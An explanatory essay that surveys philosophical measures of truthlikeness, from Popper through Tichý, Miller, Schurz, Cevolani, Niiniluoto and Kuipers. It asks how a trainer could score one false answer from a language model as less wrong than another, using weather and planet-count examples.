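# Rewarding the less wrong answer when both candidates are false

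## What it means for one false answer to be less wrong than another

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is how close a statement is to the whole truth about some question. Philosophers began to study it in earnest in the 1960s to compare scientific theories they took to be false. The same kind of comparison comes up in training AI models, when an overseer has to judge a model's answers and all of them may be wrong.

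The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives a simple example. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both false answers to the question of how many there are, but "nine" is much closer. If a language model produced these two answers during training and the trainer had to reward one, almost anyone would choose "nine". Stating a rule for that choice that also works for questions less simple than counting planets is much harder.

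### How training uses judgments

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on judgments of its answers. The model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers to a question, and an overseer (a person, another model or an automatic checker) judges them. Sometimes the overseer gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the policy more likely to give answers with high rewards. In other set-ups, the overseer reports only which of two answers is better. Developers can use many of these preferences to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts a score for any new answer, or they can train the policy on the preferences directly.

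When someone already knows the correct answer, the simplest overseer is a program that returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This works well if the policy is right some of the time, but on hard questions it may almost never be. If a policy answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight attempts will contain a correct answer less than 1 percent of the time. Long answers are also less likely to be entirely true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer false. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, an answer with twenty claims is entirely true only about 36 percent of the time, and an answer with a hundred claims about 0.6 percent of the time.

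When every answer in a batch is wrong, the checker gives "nine" and "nine billion" the same reward of 0. To get more out of such a question, a trainer has to compare the wrong answers with each other. The simplest training example for this is a wrong-over-wrong pair, which consists of two false answers and a label marking the less wrong one.

### Complete and incomplete answers

Closeness is easy to judge for planet counts because they lie along a line. It is usually harder to judge because most questions ask about several things at once. In 1974 the philosopher Pavel Tichý used a toy example, still discussed in the literature, that describes the weather by three features: hot, rainy and windy. Each feature either holds or fails, so there are eight possible descriptions. Philosophers call the chosen set of basic features the framework.

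Each of the eight descriptions is a complete answer because it settles every point in question. Exactly one complete answer is true. Suppose it is "hot, rainy and windy". An incomplete answer leaves several complete answers open. For example, "hot and rainy" leaves two open, and "hot" leaves four. The more an answer rules out, the more content it has. "Hot and rainy" is logically stronger than "hot", since it implies "hot" and adds that it is rainy. "Hot or not hot" has no content because it rules out nothing.

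The table lists some answers to the weather question. "Cold", "dry" and "still" mean simply not hot, not rainy and not windy.

| Answer | True or false | Complete answers left open | Errors in those complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 1 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | True | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Hot | True | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 8 | 0 to 3 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | False | 1 | 1 |
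| Cold, dry and windy | False | 1 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 1 | 3 |
| Cold | False | 4 | 1 to 3 |

The three false complete answers have an obvious order, from one error to three. This order comes from likeness, or how similar the situation in the answer is to the actual one. A right/wrong check can't detect the order, and neither can a measure of content, because all complete answers in this framework rule out the same amount.

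Incomplete answers are harder to compare. "Cold" is compatible with four situations, ranging from one with a single error to one with all three features wrong. "Cold, dry and windy" makes exactly two errors. Whether "cold" is better or worse depends on how one combines the four situations into a single verdict, and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so.

### Probability, vagueness and merely being true

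Truthlikeness differs from the probability that a statement is true, though people often confuse the two. *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, a companion page in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani, distinguishes them. The statement that the number of planets is zero or more is certain to be true, but it is a poor approximation to the whole truth about the number. Adding a claim to a statement can never raise its probability, but adding a true claim may bring it closer to the whole truth. Of all the true answers to a question, the complete one is the closest to the truth and the least probable on the evidence.

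Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, distinguishes probability, which concerns how a statement fits the evidence, from truthlikeness, which concerns how it fits the facts. If the sun is shining from a blue sky, "it is somewhat cloudy" is nearer the truth than "it is raining", whatever the evidence was. A forecaster with good data might reasonably have thought rain much more likely. Similarly, for someone who knows that there are eight planets, "nine" and "nine billion" both have probability zero, but "nine" is far closer to the truth.

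Closeness to the truth can also be confused with degree of truth, which some philosophers attribute to vague statements such as "Alan is tall." Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. Then "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is plainly false but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" may be true to a fairly high degree, but it conveys much less about his height. So a plainly false statement can be closer to the whole truth than one that is true to a high degree.

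"Closeness" has a different meaning in Nicholas Smith's well-known account of vagueness. Smith proposed that a predicate is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter to it, the statements applying it to them are very similar in respect of truth. For example, two people who differ in height by a millimetre should be tall to nearly the same degree. Smith's closeness compares the degrees of truth of two statements, not how far either is from the facts. Weatherson (2004) disputes the claim about degrees in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*. A friend waiting for a lunch guest may treat "he's late" as true to degree 0.6 just before a quarter past twelve and 0.8 just after, a jump in truth even though "late" is surely vague. Whoever is right about "late", the size of an error in minutes has no such jump. If the guest arrived at 12:16, "he arrived at 12:14"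 is false by two minutes and "he arrived at 12:15" is false by one.

The last distinction, between closeness to being true and closeness to the whole truth, is the easiest to miss and probably matters most for a reward. One natural way to judge how close an answer is to being true is to look at the best possibility it leaves open. By that standard "nine planets" and "nine or more planets" do equally well, since nine is the closest either gets to the true number, eight. But "nine or more" also leaves open nine billion, so it gives a questioner much less information. Every true answer scores perfectly by this standard, including "zero or more", so an overseer who rewarded only closeness to being true would encourage the policy to answer every hard question with something empty. Truthlikeness, in the sense that philosophers have tried to define, is closeness to the whole truth, so it depends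 on how much an answer conveys as well as how accurate it is.

### Why Popper needed the notion

The philosopher of science Karl Popper was the first to try to define truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth. The motive was to reconcile three beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as realism, optimism and fallibilism. A realist thinks that inquiry aims at the truth, an optimist thinks that the history of inquiry shows progress towards that aim, and a fallibilist thinks that our theories are false, or very likely false, and that other false theories will replace them. If all false theories are equally far from the truth, replacing one with another can't be progress. The three beliefs are therefore compatible only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

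Many false theories in the history of physics seem less wrong than the ones they replaced. Scientists once thought atoms were fundamental, and later thought protons, neutrons and electrons were. The later view was also false, since protons and neutrons have parts, but it looks like an improvement. Popper's favourite comparison was between theories of gravity. In a passage that Johansson quotes, he wants to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory, though perhaps not true, is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

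In his early philosophy, Popper had no way to call one false theory less wrong than another. He described how theories fail, which left progress as a series of failures. He also valued bold theories, which are improbable because they rule out a great deal, so he could not use probability to measure success. He eventually proposed a definition that compared the true and false consequences of theories. The definition had a fatal flaw, but a way to compare false theories was still needed.

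A trainer whose policy keeps producing wrong answers is in much the same position as Popper's historian of science ranking the theories of Newton and Einstein. But while the historian's ranking leaves both theories unchanged, the trainer's ranking changes what the policy will answer next, so a mistake in the ranking affects later answers.

### The view that falsity has no degrees

Not everyone accepts that "less wrong" means anything. Elliot Temple, who developed a philosophy called Critical Fallibilism from Popper's work, argues in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* that an idea either succeeds or fails at a purpose, and that adding up its merits is a mistake. An airplane with many good features can still crash because of one engine fault. A large yard can't settle whether to buy a house, but a buyer who needs four bedrooms can reject a house with three. Temple is writing about arguments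 in general and does not discuss truthlikeness, but his argument applies directly. If the purpose is to state the number of planets, "nine" and "nine billion" both fail, and on this view neither is less wrong.

An obvious reply is to change the purpose. "Give a number within two of the right one" is also a pass/fail test, and "nine" passes it. A series of such tests, each looser than the last, gives degrees of wrongness using only passes and failures. One false answer is less wrong than another if it starts to pass earlier in the series.

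Wendy Parker does something similar for scientific models in *Model Evaluation* (2020). Scientists usually know from the outset that a model contains false assumptions, so Parker recommends asking whether it is adequate for a given purpose. Some purposes are all or nothing, such as identifying the source of a contaminant in a river. Others can be achieved to different degrees, such as predicting how hurricanes develop. For these, Parker ranks the possible achievements from barely acceptable to best, and judges a model's fitness by the highest one it is adequate for.

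This answers the claim that falsehoods cannot be ranked at all, but not the weaker and more troublesome claim that any ranking depends on what the answer is for. Johansson gives the example of a bus that leaves at 18.30, where "18.40" is closer to the truth than "19.00". A passenger who believes either one will miss the bus. A third false answer, "18.00", is off by thirty minutes rather than ten, but it is the only one of the three that gets the passenger to the stop in time. Ranking by closeness puts "18.40" above "18.00", and ranking by usefulness reverses them. A trainer who asks an overseer for "the better answer" has not said which ranking to use.

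### What a trainer would have to settle

The philosophical literature splits the subject into a logical, an epistemological and an axiological problem, and each has a counterpart in training.

The logical problem is how to define closeness to the truth so that it orders easy cases like the weather correctly and still gives sensible results elsewhere. Johansson thinks a formal definition is unnecessary. People could tell richer countries from poorer ones before economists had an index of national income, and in Johansson's view they can compare theories in the same informal way. That might be enough for a human overseer who only states preferences, but a program that has to return a number needs a formal definition.

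Critics have long argued that truthlikeness is unnecessary when we can find out the truth and impossible to apply when we cannot. The first objection has less force in training than in philosophy, because an overseer who knows the truth can still use a measure of closeness to it to teach a policy that has not learned it. The second applies in full to questions that nobody can yet answer.

For philosophers, the axiological problem is what makes a truthlike belief valuable. A trainer has the more practical problem of finding out whether rewarding a policy for less wrong answers will make it right more often, or will only bring its false answers closer to the truth.

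## Counting the true and false consequences of an answer

Karl Popper's definition of truthlikeness in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) starts from the fact that false statements can have true consequences. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, but it implies that it rained last Sunday, which may be true. Popper called the true consequences of a theory its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. A theory comes closer to the truth if it gains truth content without gaining falsity content, or loses falsity content without losing truth content.

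A is at least as close to the truth as B if every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A, and every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B. A is closer if, in addition, A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false one that A lacks. Under this definition, one answer has more true or false consequences than another only if it has all of the other's and at least one besides. If A and B each have a true consequence that the other lacks, the definition does not rank them.

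Counting consequences works well for true answers. They have no false consequences, so only their strength matters. "Hot and rainy" is stronger than "hot", so it is closer to the truth. The complete true answer ranks highest and "hot or not hot" ranks lowest.

### Why no false answer ranks above another

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that the definition fails for false theories, the ones Popper wanted to compare. In *Popper on Truthlikeness*, Oddie (1986) adds that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 but never published it.

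*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the proof in two halves of a few lines each. Suppose that A and B are both false, and that A has a true consequence t that B lacks. Since A is false, it has some false consequence f. So A implies "t and f", which is false because f is false. B cannot imply "t and f", because then it would imply t. A therefore also has a false consequence that B lacks.

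For the other half, suppose that B has a false consequence g that A lacks, and let f again be a false consequence of A. In standard logic, "if f then g" is true because f is false, and B implies it because B implies g. A does not imply it, because A implies f and would then also imply g. So if A lacks one of B's false consequences, it also lacks one of B's true consequences.

The weather example, where it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, shows both halves. Adding the truth "rainy" to the false answer "cold" gives an answer that implies a new falsehood, "cold and rainy". Dropping the falsehood "dry" from "cold and dry" leaves "cold", which no longer implies "if it is cold, it is dry". That conditional is true simply because it is not cold.

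Popper's definition can't rank "cold, rainy and windy", which makes one error, against "cold, dry and still", which makes three, although this should be the easiest comparison. The same two statements prevent the ranking. The first answer implies the falsehood "cold and rainy", which the second does not, and the second implies the truth "if it is cold, it is dry", which the first does not.

Counting the consequences instead of comparing the sets doesn't help, because subtracting the number of false consequences from the number of true ones gives zero for every false answer. With eight possible situations, there are 256 logically distinct statements about the weather. Each false complete answer implies 128 of them, 64 true and 64 false. The counts are equal because, for any false consequence x of a false answer, "x, or it is hot, rainy and windy" is a true consequence of the same answer, and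 this pairs every false consequence with a different true one, leaving none over.

Popper responded that his view of science did not need a precise definition and that an intuitive idea of progress towards the truth was enough. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls this reaction disappointing. An intuitive idea would not be enough for an automatic overseer, and a program that applied the 1963 definition could never label one false answer as better than another.

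### Measures that reward strength

Since the trouble comes from weighing truths against falsehoods, one response is to consider only the truths. On this proposal, which tempted Popper, A is closer to the truth than B if A has all of B's true consequences and at least one other true consequence.

Comparing answers by their true consequences alone ranks some false answers above others, but only by logical strength. Suppose A and B are false and A has all of B's true consequences. Take any consequence b of B and any false consequence f of A. "If f then b" is a true consequence of B, so A implies it too. A also implies f, so it implies b. A therefore implies everything that B implies.

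On this measure, adding any claim to a false answer improves it, unless the answer already implied that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese", which counts as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because the measure makes a false theory so easy to improve. In the weather example, "cold, dry and still" beats "cold", although it gets everything wrong. A policy trained on this measure would learn to pad wrong answers with invented claims.

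Miller and the philosopher Theo Kuipers each developed another kind of measure, based on the possibilities an answer leaves open. The distance between two answers is their symmetric difference, meaning the possibilities that one leaves open and the other does not. The simplest version counts these possibilities. "Hot" leaves four complete answers open, including the true one, so its distance from the whole truth is three. "Cold" also leaves four open but excludes the true one, so its distance from the whole truth is five.

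Every false complete answer is at distance two from the truth, because it allows one false situation and excludes the true one. "Cold, rainy and windy" therefore ties with "cold, dry and still", and "ten planets" ties with "ten billion planets" if the two rule out equally much. The measure depends on how many possibilities an answer leaves open and whether the true one is among them, but not on how much the others resemble it.

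Because the measure counts possibilities, it also favours the stronger of two false answers. "Cold, dry and still" scores two and so counts as closer to the truth than "cold", which scores five, so the child's play objection returns. "Cold, dry and still" even counts as closer than the true answer "hot", which scores three. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie calls the principle that stronger falsehoods are closer to the truth "as counterintuitive as it gets". Kuipers (1992) came to call the simple definition "naive" and set out to refine it, because some mistaken models may be more similar to the right one than others.

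### Keeping only the relevant consequences

The other way to repair Popper's definition still compares true and false consequences but counts only some of them. Schurz (2021), in *Probabilistic truthlikeness, content elements, and meta-inductive probability optimization*, traces the definition's failure to two kinds of unnatural consequence. For example, Newton's physics has the true consequence that the planets move in ellipses and the false consequence that the sun is the centre of the universe. The conjunction of these two claims should not count as another false consequence, and "the planets move in ellipses or the moon is made of green cheese" should not count as another true one.

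The Tichý–Miller proof needs both a redundant conjunction, "t and f", and a consequence weakened by an unrelated alternative, "if f then g". The second is equivalent to "not f, or g", which weakens g by adding "not f" as an alternative.

Schurz and Weingartner (2010), in *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem*, call their repair the relevant element approach. In a simple framework like the weather, a relevant element is a basic claim, such as "hot" or "not rainy", or several basic claims joined by "or". It must follow from the answer, and every feature in it must matter. A feature doesn't matter if the element would still follow with any other feature in its place. "Hot or rainy" is therefore not a relevant element of "hot", because "hot" also implies "hot or windy" and "hot or" anything else. Logically equivalent elements count once, so an answer gains nothing by repeating a claim in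 other words.

Answer A is at least as close to the truth as answer B if A's true elements together imply B's true elements, and A's false elements all follow from B's false elements.

| Answer | True elements | False elements |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and not rainy | Hot | Not rainy |
| Not rainy | None | Not rainy |
| Not hot and not rainy | None | Not hot; not rainy |

"Hot and not rainy" is closer to the truth than "not rainy" because it contains the same error and an additional truth. "Not rainy" is closer than "not hot and not rainy" because it contains one fewer error. Neither comparison is possible under Popper's definition. The three false complete answers from the earlier example are also ranked correctly, from one error to three. But "cold, rainy and windy" and "hot, dry and windy" remain unranked, because each gets something right that the other gets wrong.

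### Rebuilding an answer from its parts

A list of relevant consequences fairly represents an answer only if someone could reconstruct the answer from the list. Otherwise the comparison leaves out part of the answer's content. Several natural definitions of relevance don't meet this condition.

The simplest definition counts only the basic claims that an answer implies. It works for an answer such as "hot and not rainy", but "hot or rainy" and "cold or dry" imply no basic claims, so it treats them both like "hot or not hot", although one is true and the other false. In 1994, Burger and Heidema proposed a broader definition, which counts any implied statement built with "and" and "or" either entirely from true basic claims or entirely from false ones. This separates "hot or rainy" from "cold or dry", but "cold or rainy" and "hot or dry" still have no consequences to count, because each mixes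 a true claim with a false one.

Schurz and Weingartner's elements pass the test in simple frameworks. For example, the answer "if it is hot it is rainy, and if it is rainy it is not windy" has three relevant elements: "cold or rainy", "not rainy or not windy" and "cold or not windy". The last follows from the other two together, but it still counts because every part of it matters. Only the first is true. For languages that contain "all" and "some", Schurz had to allow the elements a more powerful logical vocabulary to prove in general that they preserve the whole answer.

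Gemes (2007), in *Verisimilitude and content*, thinks Popper's mistake was to define content by consequences, and so starts from a new account of what belongs to a statement's content. The two repairs are close in practice, since Schurz describes Gemes's content parts as similar to relevant elements but less finely divided. All of these proposals depend on which features the framework treats as basic, so a change of vocabulary can change how the answers rank.

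### Letting a false answer beat an empty truth

The repaired comparison still has one of the defects of Popper's. It can never rank a false answer above a true one, because a true answer has no false elements and a false answer has at least one. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets two of three features right, but an overseer who followed this rule could never prefer it to the empty truth "hot or not hot".

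Schurz and Weingartner deal with this by scoring each element and adding the scores. A true basic claim counts +1, a false one −1 and an empty truth 0. "Cold, rainy and windy" scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which is higher than the empty truth's 0. They proved that scoring gives the same ranking as the original comparison wherever that comparison ranks the two answers.

Claims joined by "or" convey less, so they count for less. In a framework with n features, a true element with k alternatives, of which v are true, scores

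(v / k) × (n − k + 1)! / n!

A false element's score is the negative of the second factor. With three features, "hot or rainy" scores 1/3 and "hot or dry" scores 1/6. The second factor is meant to keep weaker truths from adding up to more than a stronger one. "Hot or rainy" and "hot or windy" are together weaker than "hot", and their scores add up to 2/3, while "hot" scores 1.

The weights answer the child's play objection, since an answer now loses a point for an invented claim about green cheese. But an answer can make up for an error with an unrelated truth. If the framework for a question about planets included the capital of France, "nine planets, and Paris is the capital of France" would score 0 and "nine planets" would score −1. A trainer using such a score has to decide which claims belong to the question as well as which are true. Trainers have to make a similar choice when they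 use factuality scores that check a language model's answer claim by claim.

Generalisations show how much the weights matter. In Schurz's version for languages with "all" and "some", the elements of "all the planets are rocky" are the general claim itself, "some planet is rocky", and a separate claim for each named planet. Four of the eight planets are rocky, so the separate claims cancel out, and the false general claim cancels out the true "some planet is rocky". The total is 0, the same as for saying nothing. One could reasonably think this too lenient on such a sweeping error, or too harsh on an answer that is right about half the planets. The sum also needs a finite list of elements, which is a restriction for theories about infinitely many objects.

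### Consequences that follow only in part

Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, start from the simplest list, which contains only basic claims, and use partial entailment to recover the information it misses. "Hot or rainy" does not imply "hot", but it makes it more likely. It is hot in four of the eight possible situations and in four of the six that fit "hot or rainy", so the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. "Hot or rainy" therefore partially entails "hot", and they measure the information as twice the increase, here 1/3. Doubling makes the measure 1 when a claim follows completely.

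An answer's score is its information about basic truths minus its information about basic falsehoods, divided by the number of features. "Hot or rainy" gives 1/3 about "hot", 1/3 about "rainy" and nothing about the wind, so it scores 2/9, or about 0.22. "Cold, rainy and windy" is false but scores 1/3, which is higher than the score for "hot or rainy", even though that answer is true and has some content.

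The table compares the three numerical measures. Each total in the Schurz and Weingartner column is divided by three so that both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Answer | True or false | Symmetric difference (lower is closer) | Schurz and Weingartner (higher is closer) | Cevolani and Festa (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | True | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
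| Hot or rainy | True | 5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Hot or dry | True | 5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Hot or not hot | True | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | False | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hot and dry | False | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold or dry | False | 7 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Cold | False | 5 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cold, dry and windy | False | 2 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns match for every answer that is a plain list of basic claims. In both columns, "cold" ties with "cold, dry and windy" because the second answer adds one error and one truth.

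The two scores treat answers containing "or" differently. Schurz and Weingartner's score always rises when a true answer becomes stronger, as Popper wanted, but Cevolani and Festa's can fall. On their score, "hot or dry" gets 0 because its information about the truth "hot" exactly offsets its information about the falsehood "dry". Adding "or windy" makes the answer weaker but raises its score to about 0.05, because the answer now carries a little true information about the wind.

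Cevolani and Festa were surprised by the reason for this. They proved that their score always ranks answers the same way as Tichý and Oddie's measure, which is based on similarity. For each situation an answer leaves open, that measure finds the share of features that match the actual weather, then averages the shares. Doubling the average and subtracting one gives Cevolani and Festa's score exactly. So methods based on consequences and on similarity, which philosophers had treated as rivals, can turn out to be the same.

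Philosophers disagree about false answers containing "or". Both scores rank "cold or dry" above "cold" because it asserts a weaker falsehood. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto objected to Cevolani and Festa that "cold or dry" conveys less than "cold", while the best possibility it leaves open is no better. In *Truthlikeness: old and new debates* (2020), Niiniluoto finds fairly wide agreement about theories that are plain conjunctions and says the main approaches differ especially over false disjunctions. The agreement about conjunctions is mildly encouraging for training, since a long answer from a language model is mostly a conjunction of claims. The choice of measure would mainly change the reward for hedged answers, which offer several alternatives.

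### When the basic claims are numbers

So far, "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" both score −1, because each makes one basic claim about the number and that claim is false. Schurz therefore lets a numerical claim score from −1 to +1. An exact value scores +1, an error as large as the average error of a random guess scores 0, and the largest possible error scores −1.

This scale requires a fixed range of possible values. If the range is 0 to 30 planets, the average error of a random guess is 10, so "nine" scores 0.9 and "thirty" scores −0.6. If the range is 0 to 300, "nine" scores 0.99 and "thirty" scores 0.78. "Nine" scores higher in both cases, but widening the range moves "thirty" from worse than saying nothing to much better, even though the answer and the number of planets are the same.

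## Measuring how far an answer lies from the truth

Scoring a numerical claim by the size of its error uses likeness, the similarity between the situation an answer describes and the actual one. In the 1970s the philosophers Pavel Tichý and Risto Hilpinen independently defined truthlikeness entirely in terms of likeness. Their approach first gives each complete answer a distance from the truth. An incomplete answer leaves several complete answers open, so the second step combines their distances into one number.

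As Niiniluoto (2021) recounts in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, Hilpinen borrowed a picture from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, with the actual world at the centre of nested spheres and less similar worlds further out. Hilpinen took these spheres as given, while Tichý showed how to calculate them, at least for simple questions like the weather.

### Distance between complete answers

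Tichý counts the features on which two descriptions disagree. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 from the truth and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. If the eight possible descriptions are drawn as the corners of a cube, with each edge changing one feature, the distance between two descriptions is the number of edges on the shortest route between them. Philosophers call this the city-block distance, and computer scientists call it the Hamming distance.

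A simple count treats every feature as equally important. Oddie points out that we can also weight them, for example by counting an error about temperature twice. The distance is then the total weight of the features that an answer gets wrong. With equal weights, "cold, rainy and windy" (distance 1) is closer to the truth than "hot, dry and still" (distance 2). If temperature counts double, the two answers tie at 2. If it counts triple, "hot, dry and still" is closer, with a distance of 2 against 3. A trainer scoring answers about a medicine might reasonably count an error about the dose more heavily than one about the manufacturer, but someone has to decide how much more. Describing the same weather with a different set of features can also reverse which answer is closer.

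For a question about a number, the obvious distance is the difference between the answer and the true value. "Nine planets" is at distance 1 and "ten planets" at distance 2. This is usually sensible, but Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, gives several examples where it isn't:

- A house contains 90 legs, all belonging to people with two legs each. "91" is off by one and "94" by four, but "94" seems closer because "91" is impossible.
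- Someone has received 8 dollars. "4" is off by four and "16" by eight, but each is wrong by a factor of two, so one could plausibly call them equally close.
- Romania's national day marks an event of 1918. "1929" is only eleven years off, but "1859" is arguably the better answer, because Wallachia and Moldavia united in that year and nothing comparable happened in 1929.

A different distance measure can handle the second example. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, compares two quantities by dividing the smaller by the larger, which gives both "4" and "16" a similarity of 1/2 to the true value of 8. But this makes the similarity of zero to any positive number 0, so "no planets" would be further from the truth than "nine billion planets". The other two examples depend on background knowledge about legs and Romanian history, which no general formula for comparing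 two numbers contains. Mărginean concludes that no single formula fits even most of the cases.

### Six rules for incomplete answers

Suppose that we have settled on a distance for complete answers. "Cold" leaves four of them open, with 1, 2, 2 and 3 errors. Philosophers have considered at least six ways of turning such a list into a single distance:

- Min is the smallest distance on the list, here 1.
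- Max is the largest, here 3.
- The min-max average is halfway between the two, here 2.
- The sum adds up all the distances, here 8.
- The average divides the sum by the number of complete answers left open, here 8 / 4 = 2.
- Min-sum is halfway between min and the sum, here (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5.

Tichý and Oddie favour the average. Niiniluoto first suggested the min-max average in 1977 and later preferred a version of min-sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has proposed the sum by itself as a measure of truthlikeness. Niiniluoto uses it to measure how uninformative an answer is, since every false possibility the answer leaves open adds to the sum, and the distant ones add the most.

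The table applies the six rules to eight answers, with all features weighted equally. Lower numbers are closer to the truth.

| Answer | True or false | Errors in each complete answer left open | Min | Max | Min-max average | Average | Sum | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot | True | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
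| Hot or not hot | True | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Hot, rainy and still | False | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold | False | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Cold or dry | False | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.83 | 11 | 6 |
| Cold and dry | False | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | False | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold". These must be slips, since its own sums of 4 and 8, divided by four, give 1 and 2.)

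Min and max are both too crude. Min measures only closeness to being true, so every true answer gets a perfect 0, even "hot or not hot". Max does distinguish between true answers, but "hot or not hot" has the largest possible max, so no false answer can score worse than this uninformative one.

Hilpinen used both min and max without averaging them. On this definition, one answer is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. "Cold and dry" is closer than "cold, dry and still", a comparison that was impossible under Popper's definition. But a false answer can never rank above a true one, because its min is always worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, under Hilpinen's definition, Newton's theory comes no closer to the truth than an empty truth.

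In the table, the average and the min-max average differ only for "cold or dry". They agree on every answer that is a plain list of claims about separate features. For such an answer, both equal

number of false claims + ½ × number of features not mentioned.

This formula makes the average easy to interpret as a penalty, with 1 point for a false claim, ½ for leaving a feature out and 0 for a true claim. Compared with leaving a feature out, a guess therefore gains as much if it is right as it loses if it is wrong.

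The two rules can give different results when an answer offers alternatives. For example, "9, 10 or 20 planets" seems closer to the truth than "9, 19 or 20 planets", because 10 is nearer than 19 to the true number, 8. But the smallest distance from the truth is 1 and the largest is 12 in both answers, so the min-max average is 6.5 for both. The average distance is 5 for the first answer and 8 for the second.

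Every rule except min also has trouble with open-ended answers. Mărginean considers a house with ten people in it and the false answers "fewer than 8" and "more than 12". The first allows the numbers from 0 to 7, whose average distance from 10 is 6.5. The second has no upper limit, so its average distance is undefined until someone sets a maximum. If the house could hold at most 20 people, the average is also 6.5, but if it could hold 100, the average is 46.5.

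### Precise and vague falsehoods

The rules differ most on whether precision makes a false answer better or worse. "Cold, dry and still" is completely wrong. "Cold and dry" makes two of the same errors and says nothing about the wind. The average puts the vaguer answer closer to the truth, at a distance of 2.5 versus 3. Min-sum puts the precise answer closer, at 3 versus 3.5, because the precise answer leaves open one false possibility instead of two, which lowers the sum by more than the min rises.

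Most people would probably agree with the average's ranking here. "Cold, dry and still" only adds another falsehood to "cold and dry", so a measure that rewards the addition is open to the child's play objection. The table's version of min-sum even ranks "cold, dry and still" ahead of "cold", by 3 to 4.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says min-sum gives the opposite ranking, but its own figures match these.

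This is partly a problem of scale. In the weather example the min can't exceed 3, but the sum can reach 12, so taking the midpoint gives the sum far more influence. Niiniluoto's own formula, as Kuipers presents it, first scales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and then gives each an adjustable weight:

distance = a × (min / largest possible distance) + b × (sum / sum over all complete answers)

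For the weather, the two divisors are 3 and 12. The three false answers then have these distances:

- "Cold": a/3 + 2b/3
- "Cold and dry": 2a/3 + 5b/12
- "Cold, dry and still": a + b/4

If b is less than 4/3 of a, "cold" is closest to the truth, followed by "cold and dry" and then "cold, dry and still". If b is more than twice a, the order is reversed. The table's simple midpoint amounts to setting b at four times a. With equal weights of ½, the distances are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.63, which puts the answers in the intuitive order. So min-sum can avoid the embarrassing result, but only if someone chooses suitable weights.

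Kuipers has two further complaints about this formula. It adds a distance to a ratio of sums, which are different kinds of quantity. And the result for a complete answer is not simply that answer's distance from the truth, although one would expect the second step to leave complete answers as they were. Kuipers proposes three measures of closeness that instead divide by the number of possibilities an answer leaves open. The simplest is

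closeness = (1 − scaled min) / number of complete answers left open.

This measure gives "cold and dry" 1/6 and "cold, dry and still" 0, so the vaguer answer scores higher. But dividing by the number of possibilities rewards precision heavily. "Cold, dry and windy", which is wrong about two features out of three, scores 1/3, while the true answer "hot" scores only 1/4. A policy trained on this measure would score higher by guessing every feature than by stating only the one it can get right, even if most of its guesses were wrong.

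The average has problems too. "Nine planets" and "seven or nine planets" are both false, and the average is 1 for both because every possibility they leave open is off by one. Yet the second answer is vaguer and no more accurate. Niiniluoto thinks a good measure should meet thirteen conditions, one of which, "thin better than fat", rules out such ties. Min-sum meets all thirteen, though some only with suitable weights. The average fails "thin better than fat" and Popper's principle that a stronger truth is always closer, and it only half meets a third condition.

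The third condition concerns adding an alternative to an answer, which Niiniluoto thinks should improve the answer only if the new alternative is closer to the truth than all the existing ones. Under the average, it only has to be closer than the existing average. "Nine or twenty planets" is off by 6.5 on average, and adding "ten" reduces this to 5, although "nine" was already a better guess than "ten". A policy trained on the average could therefore improve a poor answer's score by adding better guesses alongside its worst ones. Whether this is good hedging or padding depends on what the trainer wants.

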